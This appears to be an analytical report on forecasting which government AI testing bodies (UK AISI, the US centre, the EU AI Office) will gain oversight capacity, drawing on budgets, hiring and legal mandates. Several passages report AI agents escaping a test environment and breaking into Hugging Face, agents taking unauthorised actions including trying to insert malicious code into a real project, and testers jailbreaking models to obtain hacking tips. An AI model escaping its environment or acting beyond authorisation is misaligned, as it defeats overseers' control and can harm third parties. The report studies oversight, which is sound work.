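# Leading indicators of government capacity to oversee AI

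## What oversight capacity is and how to judge a signal that predicts it

Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the United States has a testing centre inside the Commerce Department, and the European Union has the EU AI Office within the European Commission. Companies release new models every few months, so legislators, companies and researchers who plan around these bodies want to know which of them will be able to do the job a year or two from now.

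Outsiders can track several things that should come before that ability: budgets, recruitment, legal mandates with deadlines, testing agreements with companies, computing power, and the backgrounds of the bodies' leaders. To test whether any of these predicts that ability well, a forecaster needs to define it and choose a way to score predictions.

### Access, testing and action

Oversight capacity is a government body's ability to obtain a frontier model, test it competently and act on the result. Any such body can be assessed on each of these three abilities.

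In car safety, the answer to all three is yes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the US car-safety regulator crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. Access is rarely a problem because the regulator can buy a car from a dealer. Government testers cannot buy an unreleased AI model, and even after release, a paying customer usually gets a version with safeguards that hide part of what the model could do without them. Testers therefore want pre-deployment access, meaning use of a model before its public release. It matters a good deal how many days they get and which safeguards the developer removes for them.

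Competence at testing is the hardest of the three to see from outside. A model that fails a task under a clumsy prompt may pass under a better one, so a poor tester can report that a model is harmless when it isn't. Good testing takes people who know how to draw out what a model can do, computing power to run many trials, and specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. The best public evidence of competence is probably a finding that the developer missed or that another laboratory reproduces.

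A regulator with legal powers can act by ordering a fix, keeping a model off the market or fining its developer. A body without those powers can still warn ministers or persuade a developer to repair something before release. Persuasion counts as action if the developer changes something, but it works only as long as the developer is willing to cooperate.

A body needs all three abilities at once. It cannot oversee AI if it has excellent testers but no model to test, or if it can demand any model but has nobody able to examine it. Budget and headcount are therefore inputs to capacity and should not be used to measure it. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill on the US centre, conceded in June 2026 that nobody could yet know how much money the centre needed to do its job, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Given that uncertainty,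 forecasters should be wary of inferring the centre's capacity from its funding.

Headcounts have the same defect. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page gives the office more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists, administrative assistants and a unit for health and life science. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. Only the smaller number bears directly on testing, and it doesn't show how many of the 36 can run a good evaluation.

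### What the law lets each body do

The US centre sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Companies share details of their models with it voluntarily, and it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or hold back a release. In June 2026 it had no statute of its own, though a House committee had just approved a bill that would write it into law, as Roll Call reported.

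The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, and gets access to them by working with the companies that make them. Its published list of the resources behind its work does not include a legal power to demand a model or stop a release. Its formal role is to inform governments and do research.

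The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission authority over providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and the office exercises it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access to do so, Article 93 lets it order corrective measures, and Article 101 lets it impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The office began with the mildest of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

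On paper, legal powers of this kind give an office access and the authority to act. They don't make it competent at testing, and they help only if it knows when to use them. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

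### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists sort indicators by timing. A leading indicator tends to change before the outcome of interest, as building permits do before construction. A coincident indicator changes at the same time, as industrial output does with the business cycle. A lagging indicator changes afterwards. Unemployment, for example, often keeps rising after a recovery has begun.

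Indicators of oversight capacity can be sorted the same way. A law that provides money, or an advertisement for machine-learning engineers, can be a leading indicator. Testing of an unreleased model is a coincident indicator, because it shows that the oversight body currently has access and is using it. Published evaluations and fines are lagging indicators, sometimes by many months.

Lagging indicators are more trustworthy than leading ones but are not much use for forecasting. They can also become unavailable. ABC News reported that by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the US centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Outsiders who relied on those reports could no longer tell whether the centre had stopped testing or only stopped publishing.

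How early a signal comes also depends on which outcome a forecaster is predicting. A signed testing agreement may coincide with access but come long before competent testing, and even longer before action. Anyone who calls something a leading indicator should therefore state the outcome it predicts and its lead time, which is the interval between the signal and the predicted change in capacity.

### How to score a signal

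In the 1990s economists developed a simple way to judge indicators that might warn of currency crises. In a currency crisis, a country's money quickly loses much of its value, or its central bank runs down its foreign reserves to defend it, or both. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) tracked a range of economic indicators and set a threshold for each. An indicator issued a signal when it crossed its threshold, and the signal counted as correct if a crisis came within 24 months.

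Every observation then falls into one of four cells. The table below adapts them to oversight capacity, using invented numbers for ten cases where capacity grew and ten where it did not.

| | Capacity grew | Capacity did not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Signal appeared | A: correct signal (8) | B: false alarm (4) |
| No signal appeared | C: missed rise (2) | D: correct silence (6) |

The noise-to-signal ratio divides how often the signal appears when capacity does not grow by how often it appears when capacity does. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, give the formula for crises, and it carries over unchanged:

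noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

With the numbers in the table, the ratio is 4/10 divided by 8/10, or 0.5. A ratio of 0 means the signal never gave a false alarm, and a ratio of 1 means it appears equally often whether or not capacity grows, so it doesn't help predict growth. In *Early Warning System*, Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) tested fifteen monthly indicators of currency crises and found ratios from 0.22, for a real exchange rate far from its trend, to 1.32. Exports ranked third with 0.51, so 0.5 is a respectable score.

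A forecaster can use the ratio to update a forecast. Suppose that, before looking for the signal, the forecaster gives a body a 25% chance of growing in capacity, which is odds of 1 to 3. On seeing the signal, the forecaster divides those odds by the ratio. A ratio of 0.5 doubles them to 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40%.

Counting bodies gives the same answer. Suppose 10 of 40 bodies will grow, and the signal appears for 8 of those 10 and for 12 of the other 30. That leaves 20 bodies without the signal, of which only 2 will grow. A forecaster who looks for the signal and doesn't find it should therefore lower the probability of growth from 25% to 10%. In this example, the signal's absence changes the odds by a factor of three, while its presence changes them by a factor of two.

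Eight of the table's twelve signals were correct, but the signal makes growth 67% likely only where half of all bodies grow, and the table's numbers were chosen so that half do. The ratio does not depend on that share because it is calculated from the two columns separately, so forecasters must supply their own starting probability.

A signal that rarely appears can have a low noise-to-signal ratio and still miss most crises. Berg and Pattillo took the method of Kaminsky and colleagues, fitted it to data up to April 1995, and checked its warnings from then until the Asian crisis of 1997. An alarm set to sound when the estimated chance of crisis passed 50% sounded in 6 of 460 observations and was right in 5 of them. That gives a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.07, which looks excellent, but the alarm missed 117 of the 122 observations that came before a crisis.

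Lowering the bar to 25% produced 83 alarms, of which 31 caught one of the 122 and 52 were false. The ratio rose to about 0.6. A crisis followed 37% of these alarms and 24% of the observations without an alarm. Berg and Pattillo judged this performance poor but better than guessing. These alarms support an update about as large as the one in the invented example, and it is probably unrealistic to expect a larger one from a public signal about a young agency.

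Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, found the same tension with single indicators. The real exchange rate ranked first on the noise-to-signal ratio, but only fifteenth on the share of crises in which it signalled at least once. The ratio penalises false alarms, while the share of crises caught penalises misses. False alarms matter more to a legislator deciding whether to rely on a testing body, and missed rises matter more to someone deciding whether to build a private substitute.

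Lead time also needs its own column. In *Some Policy Issues Regarding an Early Warning System*, Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000) pointed out that a signal one month before a crisis scored the same as one twelve months before, and they tabulated how early each indicator's first signal came.

### Why signals mislead

Many signals are easy to announce, but a signal is informative only if a body that is not about to grow would find it harder to produce than one that is. A budget request, the sum a US president asks Congress to provide, is not binding. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the result, according to ABC News. Announcements like these are easy to make whether or not anything follows, so they fill cell B with false alarms.

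Signals can also become less reliable once people act on them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a parliament judges an AI office by its headcount, the office can raise that number fastest by hiring whoever is easiest to hire. There is no evidence that the Commission did this, but the gap between 125 staff and 36 evaluators shows how much a headcount can overstate the capacity to evaluate. Berg and Pattillo raised a related worry that crisis warnings might stop working after publication because governments would react to them. A ratio calculated from past cases may therefore make a signal look more reliable than it will be in future ones.

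The remaining problem is that early signals come many steps before the oversight they are meant to predict. Before a promise of money leads to a corrected model, a government must win a vote, get posts approved, find people willing to fill them, get access to the model, test it competently and decide to act. If each of these six steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the previous one has, all six succeed about 26% of the time. A forecaster who waits until only two steps remain can expect success 64% of the time, but loses most of the lead time. These steps can take years. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), two years before the AI Office could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

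### How much a handful of cases can settle

Researchers who forecast currency crises had far more cases to learn from than anyone who studies AI testing bodies. Frankel and Saravelos (2010) reviewed more than eighty papers on early warning indicators and found that central bank reserves and past movements in the real exchange rate had proved the most useful across countries and crises. Reinhart and colleagues studied 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. They found banking crises harder to predict, and named the smaller number as one likely reason. Britain, the United States and the EU together provide three AI testing bodies and about three years of history. Each body offers several episodes to study, but episodes within one body share the same politics and many of the same people, so they are not independent evidence.

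A ratio based on few cases can change a lot when only one or two of them change. In the invented example, if the signal had appeared in 7 of the ten cases of growth instead of 8, and in 5 of the other ten instead of 4, the updated forecast would fall from 40% to 32%. If it had appeared in 9 and 3 instead, the forecast would rise to 50%.

Luck can also make a worthless signal look perfect. If there are only three cases of growth, a signal that appears half the time regardless of what happens next has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three. Someone who checks six such independent signals has a 55% chance of finding at least one with a perfect record. Berg and Pattillo warned of the same danger for currency crises, where researchers could search through many candidate variables to explain relatively few events.

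The AI cases can therefore expose bad signals more easily than they can prove good ones. One false alarm does not make a signal worthless, since even the respectable signal in the table gave four, but it does show that the signal is not a guarantee. The cause can usually be traced, for example to money that a legislature never provided or posts that stayed empty. If the signal fails for the same reason in a second body, a forecaster has good grounds to discount it. Successes in two or three bodies give much weaker grounds for trusting it, particularly if every new agency produces that signal in its first year anyway.

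## Britain's AI Security Institute: the signals that came before a working institute

In June 2023 the British department responsible for AI employed one researcher who had worked on frontier models. Three years later the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and was testing models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The institute's history can therefore show which signals came before this growth in capacity, and how early.

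### Money, a chair and the first researchers

Funding came first, on 24 April 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The announcement gave little reason to expect a testing body. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go to infrastructure and to buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Safety was part of the plan, largely because ministers wanted businesses and the public to trust the technology enough to adopt it.

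The purpose became clearer eight weeks later, on 18 June, when the government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. He would report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and the taskforce would concentrate on safety research before an international summit that autumn. AI companies had also committed to give it early or priority access to their models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. By midsummer, a forecaster could see funding, a senior reporting line, a public deadline and a promise of model access, but almost no staff.

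The taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had about 1,500 civil servants. Its only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth's arrival, the team, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, reported more than 50 years of combined experience (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, was to be research director. Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, became director. Hogarth (2023) reported that the team's combined experience had reached 150 years by the end of October.

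Hogarth treated this total as the team's main measure of progress, but a single senior recruit can add eight or ten years to it. A proper headcount came only in February 2024, after Sunak had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the November summit, where companies agreed to let governments test their models. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers with 168 years of experience, announced that tests of unreleased models had begun, and set a target of 50 to 60 researchers by the end of the year.

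The institute published its first test results in May 2024. In April, even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, had worked on every publicly available model it tested. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) also announced the release of Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, and reported a technical team of more than 30.

| Date | Technical staff | Other published measures |
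|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years of frontier AI experience |
| September 2023 | no figure | over 50 years |
| October 2023 | no figure | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | over 30 | |
| June 2026 | over 100 | about 200 staff in total |

The last row comes from *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advertisement for a new head. A month earlier, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave a figure of roughly 100 employees, which probably covers only the technical staff.

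The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the institute's first evaluations of frontier systems to November 2023, about seven months after the £100 million announcement. By 5 February 2024, 287 days after the announcement and 232 days after Hogarth's appointment, a team of 23 was testing unreleased models. Published results came about thirteen months after the announcement. This is fast for a new public body, and another government might not match it.

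The team then grew more steadily. It added about two people a month between February and May 2024, a pace that would have brought it to around 45 by December, short of its target. From then until June 2026 it added an average of nearly three a month. It kept growing although its leaders changed. Ilott moved to a more senior post in the department in autumn 2025, and Adam Beaumont, formerly the top AI official at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, became its third director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

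### How pay and hiring rules turned money into staff

A government can give an AI body a large budget and still fail to staff it, because civil service pay is far below what AI companies offer. Computer Weekly quoted Hogarth's second progress report, from October 2023: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Jade Leung, now the institute's chief technology officer, still took a big pay cut to leave OpenAI that same month, according to Time's *Jade Leung*.

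To recruit technical staff, the institute also offered pay well above normal civil service rates by adding an allowance to the base salary. Its advertisement for a *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* offered £145,000 at the top level, with a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The advertisement placed the job outside the government's standard pay framework for digital specialists. The allowance is ordinary income, but the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary. Most offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000, according to an advertisement for a *Research Engineer* on the institute's societal impacts team. The June 2026 advertisement for a director gave a range starting at £100,000, so a senior researcher could earn more than the head of the institute.

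A rough calculation suggests that pay rules limited hiring more than the budget did. A researcher on the top package costs about £165,000 a year with pension, before employer's tax. One hundred technical staff on that package would cost £16.5 million, a quarter of the institute's £66 million budget for 2025/26. The rest has to cover computing, grants, buildings and the other half of the staff, but the institute could probably have afforded to pay some researchers more if the rules had allowed it.

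Hiring rules were the other obstacle. The civil service normally has to fill posts through fair and open competition, while AI specialists expect to go from application to first day in about a week. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows exceptions when the service's needs justify them, but departments ordinarily seek approval for senior exceptions one at a time. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, describes a quicker method that the commission and the institute tried in 2024. Under a "class approval", the commission approves a type of role and a selection process in advance, and the institute can then appoint people who fit without seeking further approval. Candidates still face several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission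 monitored the first appointments, raised the department's allowance for exceptions, and later extended the method to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists fifteen people whom the institute appointed this way, with notification dates from April to October 2025. They included the heads of testing and of alignment, which is research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. All fifteen appointments were approved for 24 months, so the earliest end around spring 2027. Whether these people stay will be an early sign of whether the institute can keep its team.

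Class approvals began in 2024, probably too late to help hire most of the first 23 researchers, so they can't explain how the institute started. They are better evidence about how a small team grows to 100. A new agency that has money but no flexibility on pay or recruitment may well hire a first group of enthusiasts and then stop growing.

### A budget that falls after inflation

In June 2025 the government's Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) reported. This was more than double the original £100 million, but it was spread over four years. The institute's annual cash budget would fall 9%, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million in each of the next four years, according to the research budgets to 2029/30 that DSIT (2025) published on 30 October.

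Inflation makes the cut deeper. Dividing a later year's £60 million by (1 + inflation rate) once for each year since 2025/26 gives its value in 2025/26 prices. The table shows the results for two assumed rates.

| Year | Cash (£m) | Value at 2% inflation (£m) | Value at 3% inflation (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
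| 2028/29 | 60 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 55.4 | 53.3 |

By 2029/30 the institute would have 16% less buying power than in 2025/26 if inflation is 2%, and 19% less if it is 3%. To keep its 2025/26 buying power, it would need £71 million or £74 million in 2029/30, respectively. Pay for AI researchers may well rise faster than general prices, in which case the money would buy even less testing.

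DSIT described the sum as enough to maintain current operations. Of the nine budget lines it published, only those for the institute and for Britain's contribution to EU programmes were lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The budget for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, was to rise from £184 million to £400 million over the same period. DSIT called all the figures a guide, and the government has since abolished the department, so the plan could change. As it stands, the plan suggests that the institute will stay about the same size or shrink.

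The New York Times put the institute's government backing at £360 million, but a total is a poor guide to what a body can spend in a year unless the period it covers is also given.

### Access, testing and action

AI Minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute was getting pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, The New York Times reported.

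This access depends entirely on goodwill. In May 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee was already worried by press reports that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. A more serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access came back after 17 days. That is a long time for a body that had published its findings on Mythos six days after the model was announced.

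Accounts also differ on how much the companies show the institute. The institute says on its website that it has privileged access to their development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers are not told how developers train and build the top models. Both accounts could be true if the institute learns about safeguards but little about training.

There is good evidence that the institute tests competently. The New York Times reports that in spring 2026 its specialists got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips from it, and that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes use Inspect, so other specialists have judged the institute's tools worth adopting. Outsiders can't check everything, because the institute shares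 much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. In September 2026, the chair of the Commons committee examining AI complained of waiting almost two months for a meeting with the institute (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

A set of tests in July 2026 is evidence both for and against the institute's competence. The institute ran AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, through 122 cybersecurity trials. It gave them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see the most they could do. In 10 of the trials, agents took a total of 19 actions that the testers had not authorised, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a real software project. eWeek reported that the institute identified no real-world harm. The tests uncovered dangerous behaviour, but a fully competent tester would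 also have kept the agents away from real people.

The record on action is weaker. The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions about releasing models, so it works by persuasion. In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan told MPs that the institute had tested over 30 models and that its findings had led to tangible changes before deployment. Narayan has an interest in presenting the institute well, but the institute's red team, which simulates attacks, gave The New York Times a similar account of companies fixing problems and reporting back.

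However, the MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. xAI was not among the three companies Narayan named as giving access. By the definition of oversight capacity used here, Britain can test well and usually has access, but it can act only when a developer agrees.

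### The law that has not arrived

After Labour took office in 2024, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said the government would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. According to ControlAI, which campaigns for such a law, the government then promised to put the institute on a statutory basis in its response to a January 2025 AI action plan. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recorded that officials had begun drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI.

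By October 2025 the promise had weakened. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, the minister made no commitment and replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

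The incidents of summer 2026 and the loss of access in September seem to have revived the idea. On 12 October ministers said they would consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Within days the government had proposed an additional clause. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The ten gaps it listed included the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment.

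A forecaster who relied on legal mandates would therefore have missed the growth in Britain's capacity. The technical team grew from one person to more than 100 between 2023 and November 2026, with no mandate at either date. In the scoring table this is a missed rise. A forecaster who took the promise of a law as a sign of coming legal powers would also have been wrong for at least 22 months after the action plan. If the new clause passes, the mandate will have come about three years after the institute began testing. That would make it a lagging indicator of testing capacity in Britain, though it could still be a leading indicator of the power to act.

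### How much one success can prove

A fair objection to drawing lessons from Britain is that anyone who looks back from a successful institute will find some encouraging signals before its success. Suppose a good signal comes before 80% of rises in capacity and a worthless one before 50%. A forecaster who thinks a given signal is equally likely to be good or worthless, and then learns that it came before Britain's rise, should raise the probability that it is good from 50% to only 62%.

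The British case also can't show how often a signal appears without capacity following, because capacity did grow there. Other governments may have announced money and a prominent chair without gaining any capacity.

We also cannot separate the early signals from each other in this case, because the money, the chair, the direct line to the Prime Minister, the summit and the companies' promise of access all appeared within eight weeks. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the taskforce could recruit experienced researchers without asking them to move, another advantage that no announcement would have revealed.

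The order of events narrows the possible explanations a little. Class approvals and the 2025 Spending Review came too late to explain the first team. The £100 million came early enough, but ministers first meant it largely for adoption, so it probably led to a testing body only because of what they decided in June. Sunak's personal backing is a plausible cause of the fast start, but it can't fully explain the later growth, since he lost office in July 2024 and the team went on to triple under a different government.

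The case is much stronger as a counterexample. The institute learned to test frontier models without a statute, which is enough to show that testing doesn't require one, regardless of how a forecaster came to choose the case. The 17 days in September 2026 are similarly good evidence that a skilled team and a £60 million budget do not secure access when another government objects.

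## The US centre's budget: requests, authorisations and appropriations

A US president has to ask Congress for money and often gets a different sum or nothing, whereas a British government with a majority can usually count on Parliament to provide the money it announces. In 2026 the White House and members of Congress proposed annual budgets for the US centre ranging from $10 million to $100 million. By early December none of these proposals had become law, and the centre was running on a temporary extension of its 2026 budget.

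### From a request to money spent

The US government's fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named after the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. Agencies start planning much earlier. *NIST Budget Update*, by the agency officials Gates and Szakal (2026), shows that NIST, the centre's parent agency, was already preparing its fiscal 2028 request in June 2026. The Commerce Department and the White House budget office revise the figures, and the president then sends Congress the budget request.

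Congress can respond with two kinds of law. An authorisation permits a programme and may name a sum for it, but the money an agency may spend comes from an appropriation. NIST's appropriation is part of an annual act that covers the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Each chamber's appropriations committee writes its own version, the chambers agree on a common text, and the president signs it.

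A body as small as the centre may not appear in these headline figures. For fiscal 2026, its funding appeared in an explanatory statement accompanying the act. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service, quotes the statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million for the centre. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the centre less and still followed the instruction.

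After Congress appropriates money, the agency writes a spending plan, which the executive branch reviews before the agency commits the money by hiring people and signing contracts. Gates and Szakal's June presentation showed NIST's plan for fiscal 2026 under review, although negotiators had announced the budget agreement in January. A president can also attempt a "pocket rescission" by asking Congress to cancel money so late in the year that it expires before Congress decides. Senator Patty Murray wanted to restrict these in the summer of 2026, but the Senate's stopgap bill left her restriction out, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026).

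When Congress misses the 1 October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly keeps spending at last year's level. The law normally lets agencies continue existing activities but not start new ones. Congress can make exceptions, and the 2026 stopgap included some of President Trump's requests.

The current resolution covers the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December 2026. The centre gets about $2 million for that period at a rate of $10 million a year, and would have had $5.3 million at the $27 million the president requested. If Congress grants the full request, the centre can spend the difference later, but it will have lost weeks in which it might have been recruiting.

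### Three years at $10 million

The table gives the sums for the centre alone, in millions of dollars. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Fiscal year | Requested | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | none | – | – | 10 | – |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 10 | about 5 (loan) |
| 2026 | – | – | – | up to 10 | about 5 (same loan) |
| 2027 | 27 | none in NIST's summary | none in the committee's summary | nothing by early December | – |

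The enacted sums come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Commerce Department founded the centre in November 2023, a month into fiscal 2024, so that year's request came too early to include it. Congress then funded the whole of fiscal 2025 through continuing resolutions, which kept funding for NIST's laboratories at $857.2 million, the same as in 2024 (NIST, 2026).

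The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies improve their computer systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that the fund lent the centre $10 million across fiscal 2025 and 2026, and puts the centre's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a transfer of $4.3 million for IT modernisation in 2025, which may be the first instalment. If so, about $5.7 million of the loan was left for 2026.

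A forecaster who followed only appropriations would have missed this money, which raised the centre's funding by half. But it was temporary, and the fund had approved it for narrower purposes, mainly helping federal agencies adopt AI safely and testing models for dangerous uses. Under the continuing resolution, the centre probably has a third less to spend per month than in 2026, unless the Commerce Department has replaced the money. Repayment could reduce its budget further. In June 2026, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, proposed an amendment on reimbursing loans but withdrew it, according to the committee.

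### The request for fiscal 2027

For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27 million for the centre, $16 million more than its base of $11 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. Gates and Szakal later gave the total as $28 million. They probably counted nearly $1 million of inflation adjustments for NIST's whole AI programme as part of the centre's increase.

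This was the only programme increase in NIST's request. The agency's total would fall by 54%, from $1,847 million to $854 million. That figure overstates the cut to NIST's own work, because $663 million of the 2026 total was earmarks, which members of Congress had directed to particular projects, many of them outside NIST. Without the earmarks, the cut is 28%.

The administration probably wants the centre to grow, since its request adds to the centre's budget while cutting quantum research elsewhere in NIST by a third and biotechnology by more than a third. This contrast makes the request more informative than an isolated promise would be.

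NIST also attached a target that outsiders can check. With the increase, the centre would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four and five without it. The centre had already stopped publishing such reports by August 2026, so money isn't the only obstacle to meeting the target.

### What Congress has done with the request

The House appropriations committee acted before the summer. Gates and Szakal set its figures beside the request, in millions of dollars:

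| Part of NIST's budget | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |
| Manufacturing USA | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Building maintenance | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

The House followed the president's request selectively. He asked to end federal funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers, and the House kept all of it. For the laboratories, whose budget includes the centre, the House came within $4 million of his request. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the resulting cut at $119 million from the 2026 level. Because the laboratories' total would shrink, an extra $16 million for the centre would have to come from other laboratory work.

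The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to a summary by the committee's Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The committee also released an explanatory statement, where a sum for the centre would normally appear. Any such sum was still far from law. The committee had marked the bill as a draft for a coming session, so it had yet to vote on it, and the Senate would then have to agree with the House.

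Congress has therefore enacted no full-year budget for the centre. In *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026), Marcia Smith reported that the House passed the stopgap on 1 September, a month before the fiscal year began. That vote prevented an October shutdown but left full-year funding undecided. Negotiators were still working on full-year levels in mid-November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If they fail, Congress can extend the stopgap, perhaps for the whole year as it did in 2025. The centre would then most likely get $10 million for a fourth time.

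### Bills to put the centre into law

Members of Congress have tried since 2024 to establish the centre in law. The House Science Committee approved one bill on 11 September 2024 (House Science Committee Republicans, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, 2024). Representative Haley Stevens proposed deleting the bill's funding clause, arguing that Britain and Canada were spending far more, but withdrew the proposal, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The bill never became law.

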